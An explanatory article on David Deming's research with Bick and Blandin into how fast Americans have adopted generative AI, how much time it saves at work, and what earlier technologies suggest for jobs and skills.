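# David Deming on how fast generative AI is being adopted and what it means for work

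## How the survey measures adoption, and how fast adoption has been

David Deming is a labor economist at Harvard University, best known among economists for his research on social skills and how the labor market rewards them. He was a professor at the Harvard Kennedy School when his work on AI adoption first appeared in 2024. He still holds that chair, and since 2025 he has also been Danoff Dean of Harvard College, Harvard's undergraduate school. With Alexander Bick of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and Adam Blandin of Vanderbilt University, he measures how many Americans use generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, audio or video in response to prompts.

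The speed of adoption matters because a technology can change output or wages only through the people who use it. A modest aid used in millions of jobs can affect national statistics more than a tool that greatly helps a few specialists. When Bick, Blandin and Deming began their research, forecasts of generative AI's economic effect ranged from modest to very large, and there was little systematic evidence on who used it or how often. They point out in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) that most earlier studies of AI and work predate the tools that anyone can open in a browser. Deming told the Harvard Gazette in *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs* that he had often read that the technology was hype and often that it was the next big thing, and had no strong expectation of his own. When he asked people to guess the result, fellow academics guessed too low and students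 too high.

### The panel and the questions

The figures come from the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64 that Bick and Blandin have run since 2020. They modeled it on the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly government household survey that produces the official unemployment rate. They copy its questions on jobs and demographics, word for word where practical, and collect answers at about the same time of the month, so they can check their sample against a much larger official one. A pilot of the AI questions in June 2024 drew 2,551 responses. The full version started in August 2024 and has run every quarter since, with about 5,000 responses each time.

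Respondents come from a panel of about 15 million people that Qualtrics, a commercial survey company, has access to. They joined online and are paid to answer. Each completed survey costs $5.50, of which the respondent can receive 30 to 50 percent, according to *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026). Because the panel is not a random sample of the country, Qualtrics uses quotas to send invitations so that the sample resembles the population in sex, age, race and ethnicity, education, marital status, household income and region. It drops anyone who finishes in less than half the median time or won't promise to give their best answers. Its staff then remove another 1 to 3 percent of responses as suspicious.

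Even with the quotas, the sample differs somewhat from the CPS. In the 2024 waves, 33 percent of the sample had no education beyond high school, against 37 percent in the CPS, and 8 percent were unemployed, against 3 percent. The economists correct for this by weighting respondents with a method called raking, which the statistician W. Edwards Deming (not David Deming) and Stephan published in 1940. Raking adjusts respondents' weights until the sample matches the CPS on one characteristic, does the same for the next, and repeats the cycle until the sample matches on all of them at once. The characteristics include education, employment and marital status, each split by sex, and occupation.

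The AI section of the survey begins by defining generative AI and giving ChatGPT, Gemini and the image generator Midjourney as examples. Respondents then say whether they had heard of it before. Those who had not, about a quarter in 2024, skip the remaining AI questions and count as non-users. Employed respondents answer yes or no to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" A separate question covers use outside the job, and people without a job get a version that leaves out the reference to work. The phrasing follows a question about computers at work that appeared in the CPS in 1984 and five more times up to 2003. In 2001 the CPS added a similar question about the internet.

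Copying the old wording makes the technologies comparable, but the old question, "do you use", has no time limit. Someone who drafts every email with ChatGPT and someone who opens it once a month both answer yes, so follow-up questions are used to separate them. In Bick and colleagues' February 2025 draft, which pools the August and November 2024 waves, 39.6 percent of adults used generative AI at work or elsewhere: 9.2 percent had used it every day of the previous week, 23.1 percent on some days, and 7.3 percent not at all that week. For work, the adoption rate (everyone who answers yes) was 26.5 percent of employed people, and weekly use (at least once in the previous week) was 22.9 percent.

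### Whether an online panel exaggerates

People who take online surveys for a couple of dollars may be more comfortable with technology than other people of the same age and education. Weighting by age and education would not remove that difference.

Two outside checks, one stronger than the other, bear on this. In December 2024 the three economists put their questions to 4,698 people in the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes, which draws on a different company's panel. The results were close, at 40.7 percent overall and 27.1 percent at work, so the numbers are not specific to Qualtrics. But these respondents had also signed up for online surveys, so the agreement does little to show whether people who sign up are representative.

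The comparison with the Pew Research Center is more useful. Pew drew its sample from postal addresses and included people without internet access. In February 2024 it found that 27 percent of adults aged 18 to 64 had ever used ChatGPT; in the RPS that August and November, 29 percent reported using it. Pew's figure would be lower because it asked at least six months earlier, when fewer people had tried ChatGPT, but higher because it counted anyone who had ever used it. Nobody can say exactly how far these differences cancel out. Still, a gap of only two points would be surprising if the RPS panel heavily overrepresented enthusiasts.

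Newer surveys of workers have produced estimates both above and below those of the RPS. *How much time does AI save at work?*, published by CBS News in August 2026, cites Census Bureau data showing that about 55 percent of workers use AI on the job, ten points above the RPS adoption rate for that May. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant 2026) reports that 28 percent of employees used AI at least weekly in a two-year study by the polling firm Gallup and two partners. The RPS figure for weekly use at work in spring 2026 was 39.2 percent, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. Both outside surveys asked about AI in general, which, if anything, should have raised their estimates. This spread suggests that any single estimate of the level of adoption is uncertain by about ten points. Changes from one wave to the next are more reliable because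 the panel and the question stay the same.

### The personal computer and the internet

Bick and colleagues compare technologies that arrived decades apart by counting years since each one's first mass-market product. For the personal computer (PC), that is the IBM PC, released in August 1981. For the internet, they use April 1995, when the National Science Foundation shut down its backbone network and commercial traffic could flow freely. For generative AI, they use the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

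On this clock, generative AI had reached 39.6 percent of working-age adults after two years. The internet stood at about 20 percent after two years, and the PC at about 20 percent after three, the earliest point for which there are CPS data. At work the race was much closer. About 27 percent of workers used generative AI after two years, and 25 percent used a computer after three. Nearly all of the lead over the PC came from use outside work, at 34 percent against 5. (The internet data do not separate work from home.)

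Deming and his coauthors date the PC's start to 1981 because the IBM machine released that year was the first to sell over a million units. They acknowledge in a footnote that three popular home computers, the Apple II, the Commodore PET and the TRS-80, went on sale in 1977, and they disclose that they picked the dates partly by asking ChatGPT. Starting in 1977 would make the 1984 figure a year-seven result instead of a year-three one. PC adoption would then look slower and generative AI's lead larger, so 1981 is the less favorable date for their headline.

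Price is a bigger problem for the comparison. A household that wanted a PC in 1984 had to buy expensive hardware, and one that wanted the internet in 1997 needed a modem and a subscription. ChatGPT has a free version and takes no technical skill. Deming also told the Harvard Gazette that generative AI builds on the two older technologies, and that it could spread quickly because people already had computers and internet connections. Since people will try almost anything free but pay a lot only for something valuable, the 34-to-5 gap outside work reflects low cost at least as much as usefulness. The authors give the same caution about the workplace, where equal adoption of PCs and generative AI need not mean equal benefit.

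### Two sets of figures for 2024

Estimates for the same period differ between drafts of the paper. In the first draft, dated September 18, 2024, Bick and colleagues estimated that 39 percent of adults were using generative AI that August, and the February 2025 draft had the 39.6 percent given above. In the October 2025 draft, they revised the late-2024 figures to 45 percent overall and raised the estimate of weekly use at work from 22.9 to 27 percent. The version that *Management Science* accepted, also titled *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, has the same revised figures.

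The comparison with the PC also changed, but at a different time. The October 2025 draft still described work adoption as "as fast as" the PC's, while the journal version describes it as faster. The revised data fit the stronger wording better. In the current series, 33.3 percent of workers used generative AI for work in August 2024 and 31.0 percent did in November, compared with 25 percent who used computers in 1984, when the PC had been available for a year longer than generative AI had been in 2024.

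Mixing the original and revised figures overstates growth. In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, Bick, Blandin and Deming reported in November 2025 that overall adoption had risen ten percentage points in twelve months, to 54.6 percent. Subtracting the original 39 percent instead gives a rise of more than fifteen points, about a third of which comes from the revision.

### Who uses it

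The people who had taken up generative AI by 2024 look much like the people who used computers at work in 1984. In the February 2025 draft, Bick and colleagues found that about 40 percent of workers with a bachelor's or graduate degree used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 20 percent of those without one. The split for PCs was very similar. In both years, workers under 50 were much more likely than older workers to use the technology, and use rose with earnings up to roughly the 80th percentile, then fell.

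The pattern does not hold for sex. In 2024 men's adoption of generative AI at work was 7.5 percentage points higher than women's, whereas in 1984 women led men in using computers at work by 6 points. This is mostly because secretaries and other administrative staff, most of whom were women, were among the first to get computers. Generative AI use is not concentrated in those jobs, and the occupations that use it most, in computing and management, employ more men than women.

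Across occupations, generative AI adoption in 2024 correlates fairly well with PC adoption in 1984, at 0.66. Computer and mathematical jobs had the highest generative AI adoption at 43 percent, followed by management at 42 and business and finance at 41. But generative AI use was spread more evenly than PC use had been. Every broad occupation group fell between 15 and 50 percent, while for PCs in 1984 three groups were already above 50 and two were below 10. By industry, generative AI adoption ranged from 15 percent in leisure and accommodation to 58 percent in information services.

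Workers who used generative AI also earned about 21 log points (roughly 23 percent) more per week than non-users of similar education, age, occupation and industry, almost exactly the premium for computer users in 1984. Daily users earned 40 percent more than non-users. This does not show that AI raises pay, because higher-paid tasks may suit the technology better, or more productive workers may pick up new tools sooner. The authors say their data cannot tell these explanations apart.

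Managers have since pulled far ahead. Their adoption rate rose from 49.6 percent in spring 2025 to 71.9 percent a year later, according to Bick and colleagues' management series. Nearly twelve percentage points of that increase came in a single quarter, though that jump probably includes some sampling noise given the size of the group.

### Adoption since 2024

The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes the results by quarter. The table combines *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* with the companion series for use at work and outside work, all by Bick, Blandin and Deming, and uses the revised figures throughout. The last row comes from Harvard University's public website, the *GenAI Adoption Tracker*.

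| Wave | Overall, % of adults | For work, % of workers | Outside work, % of adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 44.6 | 33.3 | 36.0 |
| November 2024 | 46.3 | 31.0 | 39.3 |
| February 2025 | 48.0 | 32.7 | 41.9 |
| May 2025 | 51.9 | 35.1 | 45.9 |
| August 2025 | 54.5 | 37.4 | 48.6 |
| November 2025 | 55.9 | 40.7 | 49.7 |
| February 2026 | 57.9 | 43.4 | 51.3 |
| May 2026 | 61.8 | 45.2 | 54.8 |
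| August 2026 | 60.8 | 40.5 | – |

The share using generative AI outside work rose by almost six percentage points between August 2024 and February 2025, while the share using it for work stayed flat. Work use then rose by more than twelve points in the fifteen months to May 2026.

The August 2026 wave departs from this pattern. The overall rate fell by one point, well within the normal variation for a survey this size, but the work rate fell by nearly five. With around 3,500 employed respondents per wave, chance alone would usually move the work rate by no more than two or three points, or somewhat more after weighting, so the drop is hard to attribute to chance. Use at work may really have fallen, or that wave's respondents may have differed in a way the weights miss. One wave isn't enough to tell, and firms' own reports to the Census Bureau show no decline over the same months.

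Harvard University also updates the PC comparison on the tracker, reporting that generative AI reached about 44 percent adoption at work in a third of the time PCs took. That 44 percent is closer to the survey waves of early 2026 than to the latest one. Counting the PC from 1977, the rival start date, would also change this result, from a third to roughly a quarter.

### Why firms reported so much less

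A quarter or more of workers said they used generative AI, but only 5.4 percent of businesses reported using AI in the Census Bureau's biweekly survey in February 2024. If the business figure were the true extent of workplace adoption, the RPS would overstate it by a factor of five.

In their 2025 draft, Bick and colleagues attributed the gap to employees informally bringing in the tools before management adopts any, as they had once done with online file storage. Deming gave the Harvard Gazette the same explanation. He said companies were not forbidding the tools but were not necessarily requiring them either, and that some people like to tinker.

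By June 2026 he and his co-authors had largely changed their minds. In the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), they attribute most of the gap to the wording of the Census question, which until late 2025 covered only AI used "in producing goods or services." A company that used ChatGPT only for marketing or accounts could truthfully answer no. In European statistics, which cover both kinds of use, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is about five times the share using it in production. Applying that ratio to the United States, they estimated that 34 percent of US firms were using AI in early 2025, when the Census figure was about 7 percent.

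In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed the question to cover "any of its business functions," and the measured rate immediately jumped from about 10 percent to 17 percent. The jump confirms that wording matters a great deal, but the new rate is still well below the authors' extrapolation, which implied about 45 percent by October 2025. They suggest that a single general question still misses uses that firms recall when they read a list of specific technologies, as European firms do.

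Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, puts more weight on the fact that the Census survey counts every firm equally. Some 57 percent of US firms have fewer than five employees. Firms with 250 or more employees make up under 1 percent of firms but employ 56 percent of workers, and they are the heaviest users of AI. A survey of executives that weights firms by headcount found in November 2025 that 78 percent of the labor force worked at firms using AI, and 54 percent at firms using large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The RPS figure for that month, 41 percent, is below both and consistent with them. Allen regards the RPS as the best available source for the share of workers who use generative AI on the job.

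The Census figure has kept rising, reaching 24.6 percent of all businesses in the two weeks to October 4, 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's page that relays the official data. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) averages several recent surveys and shows rates of 40.7 percent for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8 percent for those with 20 to 49. Weighted by employment at each firm size, such rates imply that roughly a third of workers are at firms that report using AI. That share should be higher than the RPS work rate, since not everyone at such a firm uses the tools, but it is somewhat lower. Either the Census question still misses much of companies' AI use, as the executive survey suggests, or the informal use that Deming described in 2024 continues.

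## Which tasks AI is used for, and how much time it saves

Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey asks users how many hours they spend using generative AI and how much longer their work would take without it. The researchers need both answers, along with adoption rates, to estimate how much generative AI adds to output.

### From answers to hours

Respondents who used AI for their job in the previous week report whether they used it on one, several or all of their workdays. They then estimate how long they actively used it on those days by choosing a range, such as 15 minutes to an hour. These answers give only a lower and an upper limit on each person's hours of use.

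In their February 2025 draft, Bick and colleagues give the example of someone who worked 40 hours over five days and used AI on several but not all of those days, for 15 to 60 minutes a day. That person used AI for at least 1.3 percent of the week (15 minutes on two days) and at most 10 percent (an hour on four days).

They applied the same method to everyone in the November 2024 wave and found that people who had used AI that week spent between 6.0 and 24.9 percent of their work hours using it. With non-users included, the range was 1.3 to 5.4 percent of all US work hours. Bick and colleagues widened this to between 1 and 7 percent in the journal version. In a set of slides, *Generative AI in the Labor Market*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2025) reported a range of 2.0 to 8.1 percent for the first three waves of 2025. The upper limit of each range is at least four times the lower one, so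 these figures are only rough estimates of how much people use AI at work.

The slides also show that occupations differ much more in the share of workers who use AI than in how much time each user spends on it. In computer and mathematical jobs, about 63 percent of workers used AI, and those users spent about 17 percent of their hours on it. In personal services, 19 percent used it, for about 13 percent of their hours.

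### How much time users say they save

The November 2024 wave added a question asking users how many "additional hours of work" they would have needed to get the same amount done the previous week without generative AI. Bick and colleagues report that a third of users answered an hour or less and a fifth answered four hours or more. Among people who used AI every day, a third answered at least four hours. Users saved an average of 5.4 percent of their work hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. The average across all workers, including non-users, was 1.4 percent.

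These are guesses about a hypothetical week without AI, and the answer options add further bias. The options Bick and colleagues list run from "less than 1 additional hour" to "more than 4", so someone who lost an afternoon fixing a chatbot's mistakes can't report a loss, and someone who saved ten hours gives the same answer as someone who saved five. The question also holds the amount of work fixed, so it misses improvements in quality and work that people would not have attempted without AI.

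### From time saved to productivity

Bick and colleagues convert saved hours into output with a standard model of the whole economy, in which wages measure productivity, so an hour saved by someone who earns $60 an hour counts twice as much as one saved by someone who earns $30. Because AI users earn more than average, this weighting raises the saving from 1.4 to 1.9 percent.

The model then treats the saving as if the country had 1.9 percent more labor. Output rises by less than that, because production also depends on buildings and machines, and the stock of those has not grown. The economists therefore multiply by labor's share of production costs. They use 0.57, a figure from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu that adjusts for which industries AI is likely to affect, and arrive at a gain of 1.1 percent:

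ΔY/Y ≈ (1 − α) × (Σ sᵢwᵢ) / (Σ ℓᵢwᵢ) = 0.57 × 1.9% ≈ 1.1%

Here Y is output, 1 − α is labor's share, and sᵢ, ℓᵢ and wᵢ are worker i's hours saved, hours worked and wage.

Bick and colleagues call this a potential gain. They assume that workers put every saved hour into more work of the same kind, and that capital, working hours and other technology stay the same. They also assume that one worker's labor can fully replace another's, and the gain would be smaller if it can't.

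The first assumption is the most doubtful. If a manager doesn't know that AI helped an employee finish a report early, the employee may just take a longer break. The employee is better off, but the company produces no more than before. The economists raise this possibility and warn that the gains may not appear in productivity statistics, at least for a while.

Acemoglu had estimated a gain of 0.7 percent without any data on actual use. He combined an average labor saving of 27 percent, taken from experiments, with expert judgments that AI could assist 4.6 percent of all work, weighted by wages. The corresponding figures from the survey are 33 percent and 5.7 percent. The two estimates differ more in timing than in size, since Acemoglu expected the gain to build over ten years, whereas the survey estimate describes use two years after ChatGPT's release.

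Bick and colleagues get the 33 percent by dividing the 1.9 percent saving by the 5.7 percent of wage-weighted hours that people spent using AI. This means an hour with AI yields about a third more work than an hour without it. They note that their figure is close to the 27 percent from the experiments. But 5.7 percent is the midpoint of a wide range, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks. Dividing the unweighted saving of 1.4 percent by the lower and upper limits on hours, 1.3 and 5.4 percent, gives gains per hour of 108 and 26 percent.

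### Whether the gain appears in the statistics

In November 2025, Bick and colleagues updated their calculation with newer data. Time savings had risen slightly to 1.6 percent of all work hours, which, by their model, amounts to a productivity gain of up to 1.3 percent since ChatGPT's release, according to SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy*. They compared this gain with official data, which show that US labor productivity grew by 1.43 percent a year from 2015 to 2019 and by 2.16 percent a year from late 2022 to mid-2025. By mid-2025, productivity was about 1.9 percent above its old trend, so AI could in principle explain about two-thirds of the excess.

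The economists also compared industries. Where time savings were one percentage point higher, productivity growth was 2.7 points higher, according to a post on the investors' site LongPort. They caution that this correlation does not show cause and effect. The difference is also too large to come from time savings alone, since saving one hour in a hundred should raise output per hour by only about one percent. Either AI also helps in ways not covered by the question about time savings, or productivity was already growing faster for other reasons in the industries that use AI most.

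Later research has not settled whether AI is raising productivity. Information services had the highest AI use and the largest time savings of any industry in the 2024 survey. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that the sector's productivity has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than productivity in the economy as a whole. But in a Federal Reserve Board staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on total productivity still appears small. They attribute the recent pickup in productivity mostly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI.

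Part of the acceleration in productivity may have nothing to do with technology. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the think tank CSIS, explains that firms often trim surplus hours after a downturn, which raises output per hour without any new tools. In a paper for another think tank, EIG (2026), the economist Chad Syverson argues that AI may be contributing now even if something else started the acceleration, and that its role becomes more plausible the longer the acceleration lasts.

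Even if the survey estimate is right, a 1.3 percent gain spread over two and a half years is only about half a percentage point a year. Ordinary swings in the economy can easily hide or mimic an effect of that size.

### Widespread but shallow

In 2024, Bick and colleagues gave AI users a short list of tasks and asked which ones AI helped with most. Writing communications came first, with 39.5 percent of users putting it in their top two, followed by administrative tasks at 25.6 percent and interpreting, translating or summarizing at 22.7 percent. These categories are too broad to show much about which parts of a given job people use AI for.

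*What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, which Bick and colleagues wrote with Tyler Schumacher of Vanderbilt, uses O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks that make up each occupation. O*NET contains about 2,000 detailed tasks, far too many to ask each person about, so the survey identifies each respondent's occupation and shows only its ten most important tasks. Respondents select the ones they do, 4.7 on average, and AI users then mark those that AI regularly helps with. The adoption rate for a task is the share of people doing it who use AI for it. The results combine four survey waves, from August 2025 to May 2026, with about 14,000 workers.

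The authors describe AI use as "widespread but shallow." At least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80 percent of occupations, and more than 40 percent of tasks also reach that share. But fewer than 3 percent of tasks have a majority of workers using AI, and no task has more than 70 percent.

Computer and information research scientists had the highest adoption rate of any occupation, at 87 percent, and animal caretakers had the lowest, at 5 percent. Among tasks, reading documents to gather technical information had the highest rate, at 61 percent, just ahead of preparing research reports. Nobody in the sample used AI to drive trucks or collect biological specimens from patients. Some occupations had much higher rates than any single task because their workers used AI for different parts of the job.

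### How well exposure scores predict use

Before anyone had data on how people use AI, economists used exposure scores to predict how much it could affect a task or occupation. The best-known scores come from a 2024 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who judged whether a language model could at least double a worker's productivity on each task. Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs often rely on scores like these, so it matters whether they match how people use AI.

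The scores only partly match actual adoption. Bick and colleagues report that they explain between 5 and 53 percent of the variation across occupations, depending on the score, and between 7 and 44 percent across tasks. One score they plot, from 2018, falls below the stated range, at less than 1 percent. The scores that work best are based either on the assumption of more capable AI or on a comparison of an occupation's required abilities with what AI can already do.

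The table shows some of the largest misses, using the Eloundou score that assumes the most capable AI.

| Occupation | Predicted adoption, % | Actual adoption, % |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54.0 | 7.6 |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61.0 | 16.8 |
| Customer service representatives | 61.0 | 30.1 |
| Chief executives | 52.4 | 79.7 |
| Information security analysts | 57.3 | 85.4 |
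| Construction equipment operators | 19.5 | 60.7 |

Clerical workers use AI far less than the scores predict. The authors suggest that fixed procedures, weak incentives and rules on confidential data limit their use. Chief executives and security analysts have more freedom to choose their tools, and perhaps more reason to produce extra work.

The figure for construction equipment operators is less reliable. The paper includes any occupation with at least 20 respondents, and with a sample that small, an estimate of 60 percent could easily be off by 20 points. The largest misses also tend to come from the noisiest estimates.

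A worker's detailed occupation accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in who uses AI, so even a perfect occupational score would leave most individual differences unexplained. The task alone accounts for about 11 percent of the variation in whether someone uses AI for it, while the task and the person together account for 44 percent. Age, sex, race and education add very little, so the differences are mostly between people with similar occupations and demographics.

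### Whether one use leads to another

Learning could explain why some people use AI for nearly everything and others for nothing. Someone who has learned to write a good prompt for one task can apply that skill to the next. Bick and colleagues test this idea in three ways.

They first compare users in similar jobs and find that those who were already using AI six months earlier now use it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence, because early users may be keener on the technology.

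The second test is meant to remove the influence of enthusiasm. The researchers predict each worker's AI use on a set of tasks from the use reported by other people who do those tasks. A worker whose other tasks suit AI well should have more practice with it, whatever their attitude. They estimate that a ten-point increase in use on a worker's other tasks raises use on the remaining task by 5.4 to 7.0 points. In the third test, they apply the same method to life outside the job and find that using AI at work makes people about 50 percentage points more likely to use it at home.

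Both estimates assume that, among people in similar occupations, the mix of tasks is unrelated to enthusiasm for technology. The authors can compare people only within broad occupation groups, because workers in the same detailed occupation have nearly the same tasks. Within a broad group, technically minded people may well choose the jobs whose tasks suit AI, and the estimates would then overstate learning.

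The trend in hours is also hard to reconcile with a large learning effect. Average weekly hours of AI use among people who use it for work stayed flat from November 2024 to May 2026, so the growth in total use came from new users. If people use AI for more tasks as they gain experience, hours per user should have risen. But new users, who probably use AI less at first, may have held the average down. Better tools may also do more in each minute, and the survey counts only time spent actively using them.

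### What chat logs show instead

Deming has also studied AI use through OpenAI's records. He wrote *How People Use ChatGPT*, a working paper from September 2025, with six coauthors, most of whom worked at OpenAI, including Aaron Chatterji, then its chief economist. Automated classifiers sorted a sample of messages from consumer accounts by topic and purpose, so the researchers did not have to read private conversations.

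By July 2025, about 10 percent of the world's adults had started using ChatGPT. The share of messages unrelated to work had grown from 53 percent to more than 70 percent in about a year. Practical guidance, information seeking and writing together made up nearly 80 percent of conversations. Writing was the most common use at work, as in the 2024 survey. Programming made up only a small share of messages.

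The logs record what people typed, so unlike the survey, they don't depend on memory. But OpenAI owns the conversations and has a commercial interest in how useful ChatGPT appears, and outside researchers cannot check the classification against the original messages. OpenAI has since published totals by task. Bick and colleagues compare the survey with these totals and with similar data from Anthropic and Microsoft.

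The sources differ widely on which tasks AI is used for. Across 332 types of task, the correlation between the survey and the OpenAI data is only 0.11. The three companies' data also correlate weakly with one another, at between 0.08 and 0.38. In the OpenAI data, "Edit written materials or documents" accounts for more than 15 percent of chats, although only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task.

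The authors trace much of the disagreement to how O*NET describes work. Many people edit, but O*NET usually treats editing as part of a larger task, such as preparing a report or drafting a legal document. A classifier that has the text of a chat but not the user's occupation tends to choose the generic label. Similarly, when an economics professor asks for help analyzing data, the chat would count as research in the professor's field under O*NET, but a classifier may well label it data analysis, a task O*NET does not list for economics professors. Researchers who use chat logs to estimate how much each occupation relies on AI can therefore attribute AI use to the wrong occupations.

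This criticism applies to only part of Deming's own earlier paper, because the finding that people use ChatGPT heavily for writing does not depend on O*NET's categories. The survey has the opposite weakness. It covers only ten tasks per occupation, so it misses editing by anyone whose list leaves it out. When the authors group the 332 types of task into nine broad categories, the correlation between the survey and the OpenAI data rises to 0.58. Much of the dispute is therefore about labels, but some of it remains even with the broad categories. One likely reason is that the OpenAI sample leaves out employer accounts, whose users may do different work with AI from people on personal accounts.

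## What Deming expects for jobs and skills

A worker who finishes tasks sooner may take on more, or the employer may decide it needs fewer workers, so time savings alone don't determine what happens to jobs. Generative AI has been around for only a few years, so Deming bases much of his outlook on how earlier technologies changed work.

### How fast occupations have changed since 1880

Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, measured how quickly the mix of American jobs has shifted over nearly 150 years. (Christopher Ong is at Harvard, and Lawrence Summers is a former US Treasury secretary.) They sorted jobs in census data into 20 broad occupation groups and calculated each group's share of total employment. Their measure, which they call churn, adds up the changes in those shares over a decade, whether up or down:

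churn = Σᵢ |sᵢ,ₜ₊₁₀ − sᵢ,ₜ|

Here sᵢ,ₜ is group i's share of employment in year t. Suppose an economy has three occupations with 50, 30 and 20 percent of jobs, and ten years later they have 45, 33 and 22 percent. Churn is 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 percentage points, twice the 5 percent of employment that shifted, because the sum counts both the loss in one occupation and the matching gains in the others. In the real data, sales occupations fell from 10.8 to 9.1 percent of employment between 2012 and 2022, which added 1.7 points to churn.

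By this measure, the computer age has been calm. The most volatile period was 1940 to 1970, when farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points and transportation's fell from 15 to 8 percent as cars displaced railroads. Churn was also higher from 1880 to 1900 than in any decade of the digital era, though that figure covers two decades because the 1890 data are missing. The most stable years in the series were 1990 to 2017, when Carl Frey and Michael Osborne published their famous estimate that computers could soon replace nearly half of US employment.

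Churn doesn't measure change within an occupation group, such as accountants switching from paper ledgers to spreadsheets. It also doesn't account for how hard each move between groups was. Deming and his coauthors point out that leaving farming usually meant leaving home for a city.

Churn seems to have risen after 2019. Between 2010 and 2019 it was lower than in almost any earlier decade, but between 2010 and 2022 it was higher than in any period since the 1970s. Part of the increase comes from the longer period, since occupations' shares of employment can change more in twelve years than in ten. The authors also could not tell whether the changes that followed COVID-19 would last. They point to four trends behind the increase.

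| Trend | Size | The authors' explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Job growth shifts to high-paid work | From 2016 to 2022, low- and middle-paid jobs each lost about 2 points of employment share, and high-paid jobs gained just over 4 | A general upgrading of skills, with no specific role for AI |
| Low-paid service jobs stop growing | Flat for most of the 2010s, then a drop in the pandemic | Mainly rising wages and a tight labor market |
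| Science, technology, engineering and math jobs grow | From 6.5 percent of jobs in 2010 to nearly 10 percent in 2024 | Mostly demand for software and computer workers, alongside investment in AI-related technology |
| Retail sales jobs shrink | From 7.5 percent of jobs in 2013 to 5.7 percent in 2023 | Online retail, helped by predictive AI |

All four trends began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the authors thought it was probably too early to see any direct effect of language models. They give AI a direct role only in retail, where they mean the older, predictive AI that Amazon uses to recommend products, set prices and stock warehouses. AI's share of the effect there is unclear, because online shopping would have taken customers from stores even without it. Retail lost 850,000 sales jobs in the decade, while the number of stockers and order fillers rose by about a million.

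In October 2024 Deming published a post titled "A data-driven case that AI has already changed the U.S. labor market" in his newsletter, *Forked Lightning*. The data tentatively support that claim for predictive AI in retail, but not yet for generative AI.

Deming and colleagues expect routine office and sales jobs to keep declining. Secretaries, typists and similar staff fell from 5.8 percent of US jobs in 1990 to 2.2 percent in 2024. The country added about four million managers between 2013 and 2023, though some of them are probably office supervisors with a new title. For professionals and managers, the researchers expect AI to raise employers' demands more than it replaces people, "at least in the near term." Drafting a business plan or translating code would take little effort, and workers would be valued more for analyzing, making decisions and settling disagreements among coworkers.

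### What older machines suggest

Deming's posts from September 2024 draw on three earlier technologies, starting with steam, his main reason to expect slow change. Inventors built steam-powered machines in the early 1800s, but American farmers began threshing grain with them only in the 1860s. The machines raised threshing productivity more than a hundredfold, yet farms finished mechanizing only after tractor makers adopted the internal combustion engine in the late 1910s and early 1920s. "Complementary innovation was required," Deming writes in a passage that readers discuss on the forum page *Powered by hot air?* (2024), and he suspects that generative AI will need it too. Electricity also spread slowly. Steam-powered factories clustered their machines around heavy driveshafts, so owners had to rearrange the floor to benefit from electric power. Forty years after Edison's light bulb, only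 half of US factory capacity ran on electricity.

Some of the forum's readers objected that Deming credits tractors with gains that also came from fertilizer, hybrid seeds and government programs. The objection is fair, but it supports his broader point, because it means mechanization needed even more complements than he lists. A better objection is that AI has spread without decades of construction, because it runs on computers people already own. Still, opening a chatbot is much easier than reorganizing a company around one. Boles (2026) reports in *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* that Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School thinks companies' clumsy implementation is much of what is holding back large-scale disruption.

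Deming's second case is farming, which employed more than 40 percent of Americans in 1880 but about 3 percent in 1970, even though harvests grew. He explains the decline with Engel's law, the observation that people spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer. If farmers become twice as productive but people buy only 20 percent more food, farms need 60 percent as many workers (1.2 ÷ 2). For AI, this implies job losses in industries where customers soon have enough of the product, and much smaller losses in healthcare and education, which people want more of as they get richer.

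The economist James Bessen shows that employment in textiles, steel and cars first rose and then fell, and that a simple model of demand accounts for both phases. An industry might therefore add workers in the early years of AI and shed them later. Deming's argument assumes that extra output still requires people. If AI could do most of a teacher's work, growing demand for education might not create teaching jobs.

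Deming's third case is the machine shop, which he discusses in a post titled "How computers turned machinists into problem-solvers". In the early 1970s, computers began to guide lathes, drill presses and milling machines that skilled workers had guided by hand (McEwen, 2025). Workers could now program a routine job such as cutting a valve, and factories could take on more custom orders. In Deming's view, computers took over the execution and left people to solve the problems. Programmers who now review AI-written code instead of writing code themselves are in much the same position.

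This is the least reassuring of the three precedents when you consider the number of workers. Deming and colleagues write that the same techniques replaced precision production jobs, and blue-collar work as a whole fell from about 40 percent of US employment in 1960 to 20 percent by 2010. Imports and other changes also contributed. But the machinists who became problem-solvers were the ones who still had jobs, so we can learn little from their experience about what happened to those who left.

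### Betting against a jobs apocalypse

In "Shorting the AI jobs apocalypse", a post from September 2, 2025, Deming expects the prediction of mass unemployment to be wrong and calls turbulent times "windows of opportunity" for well-educated and ambitious young people.

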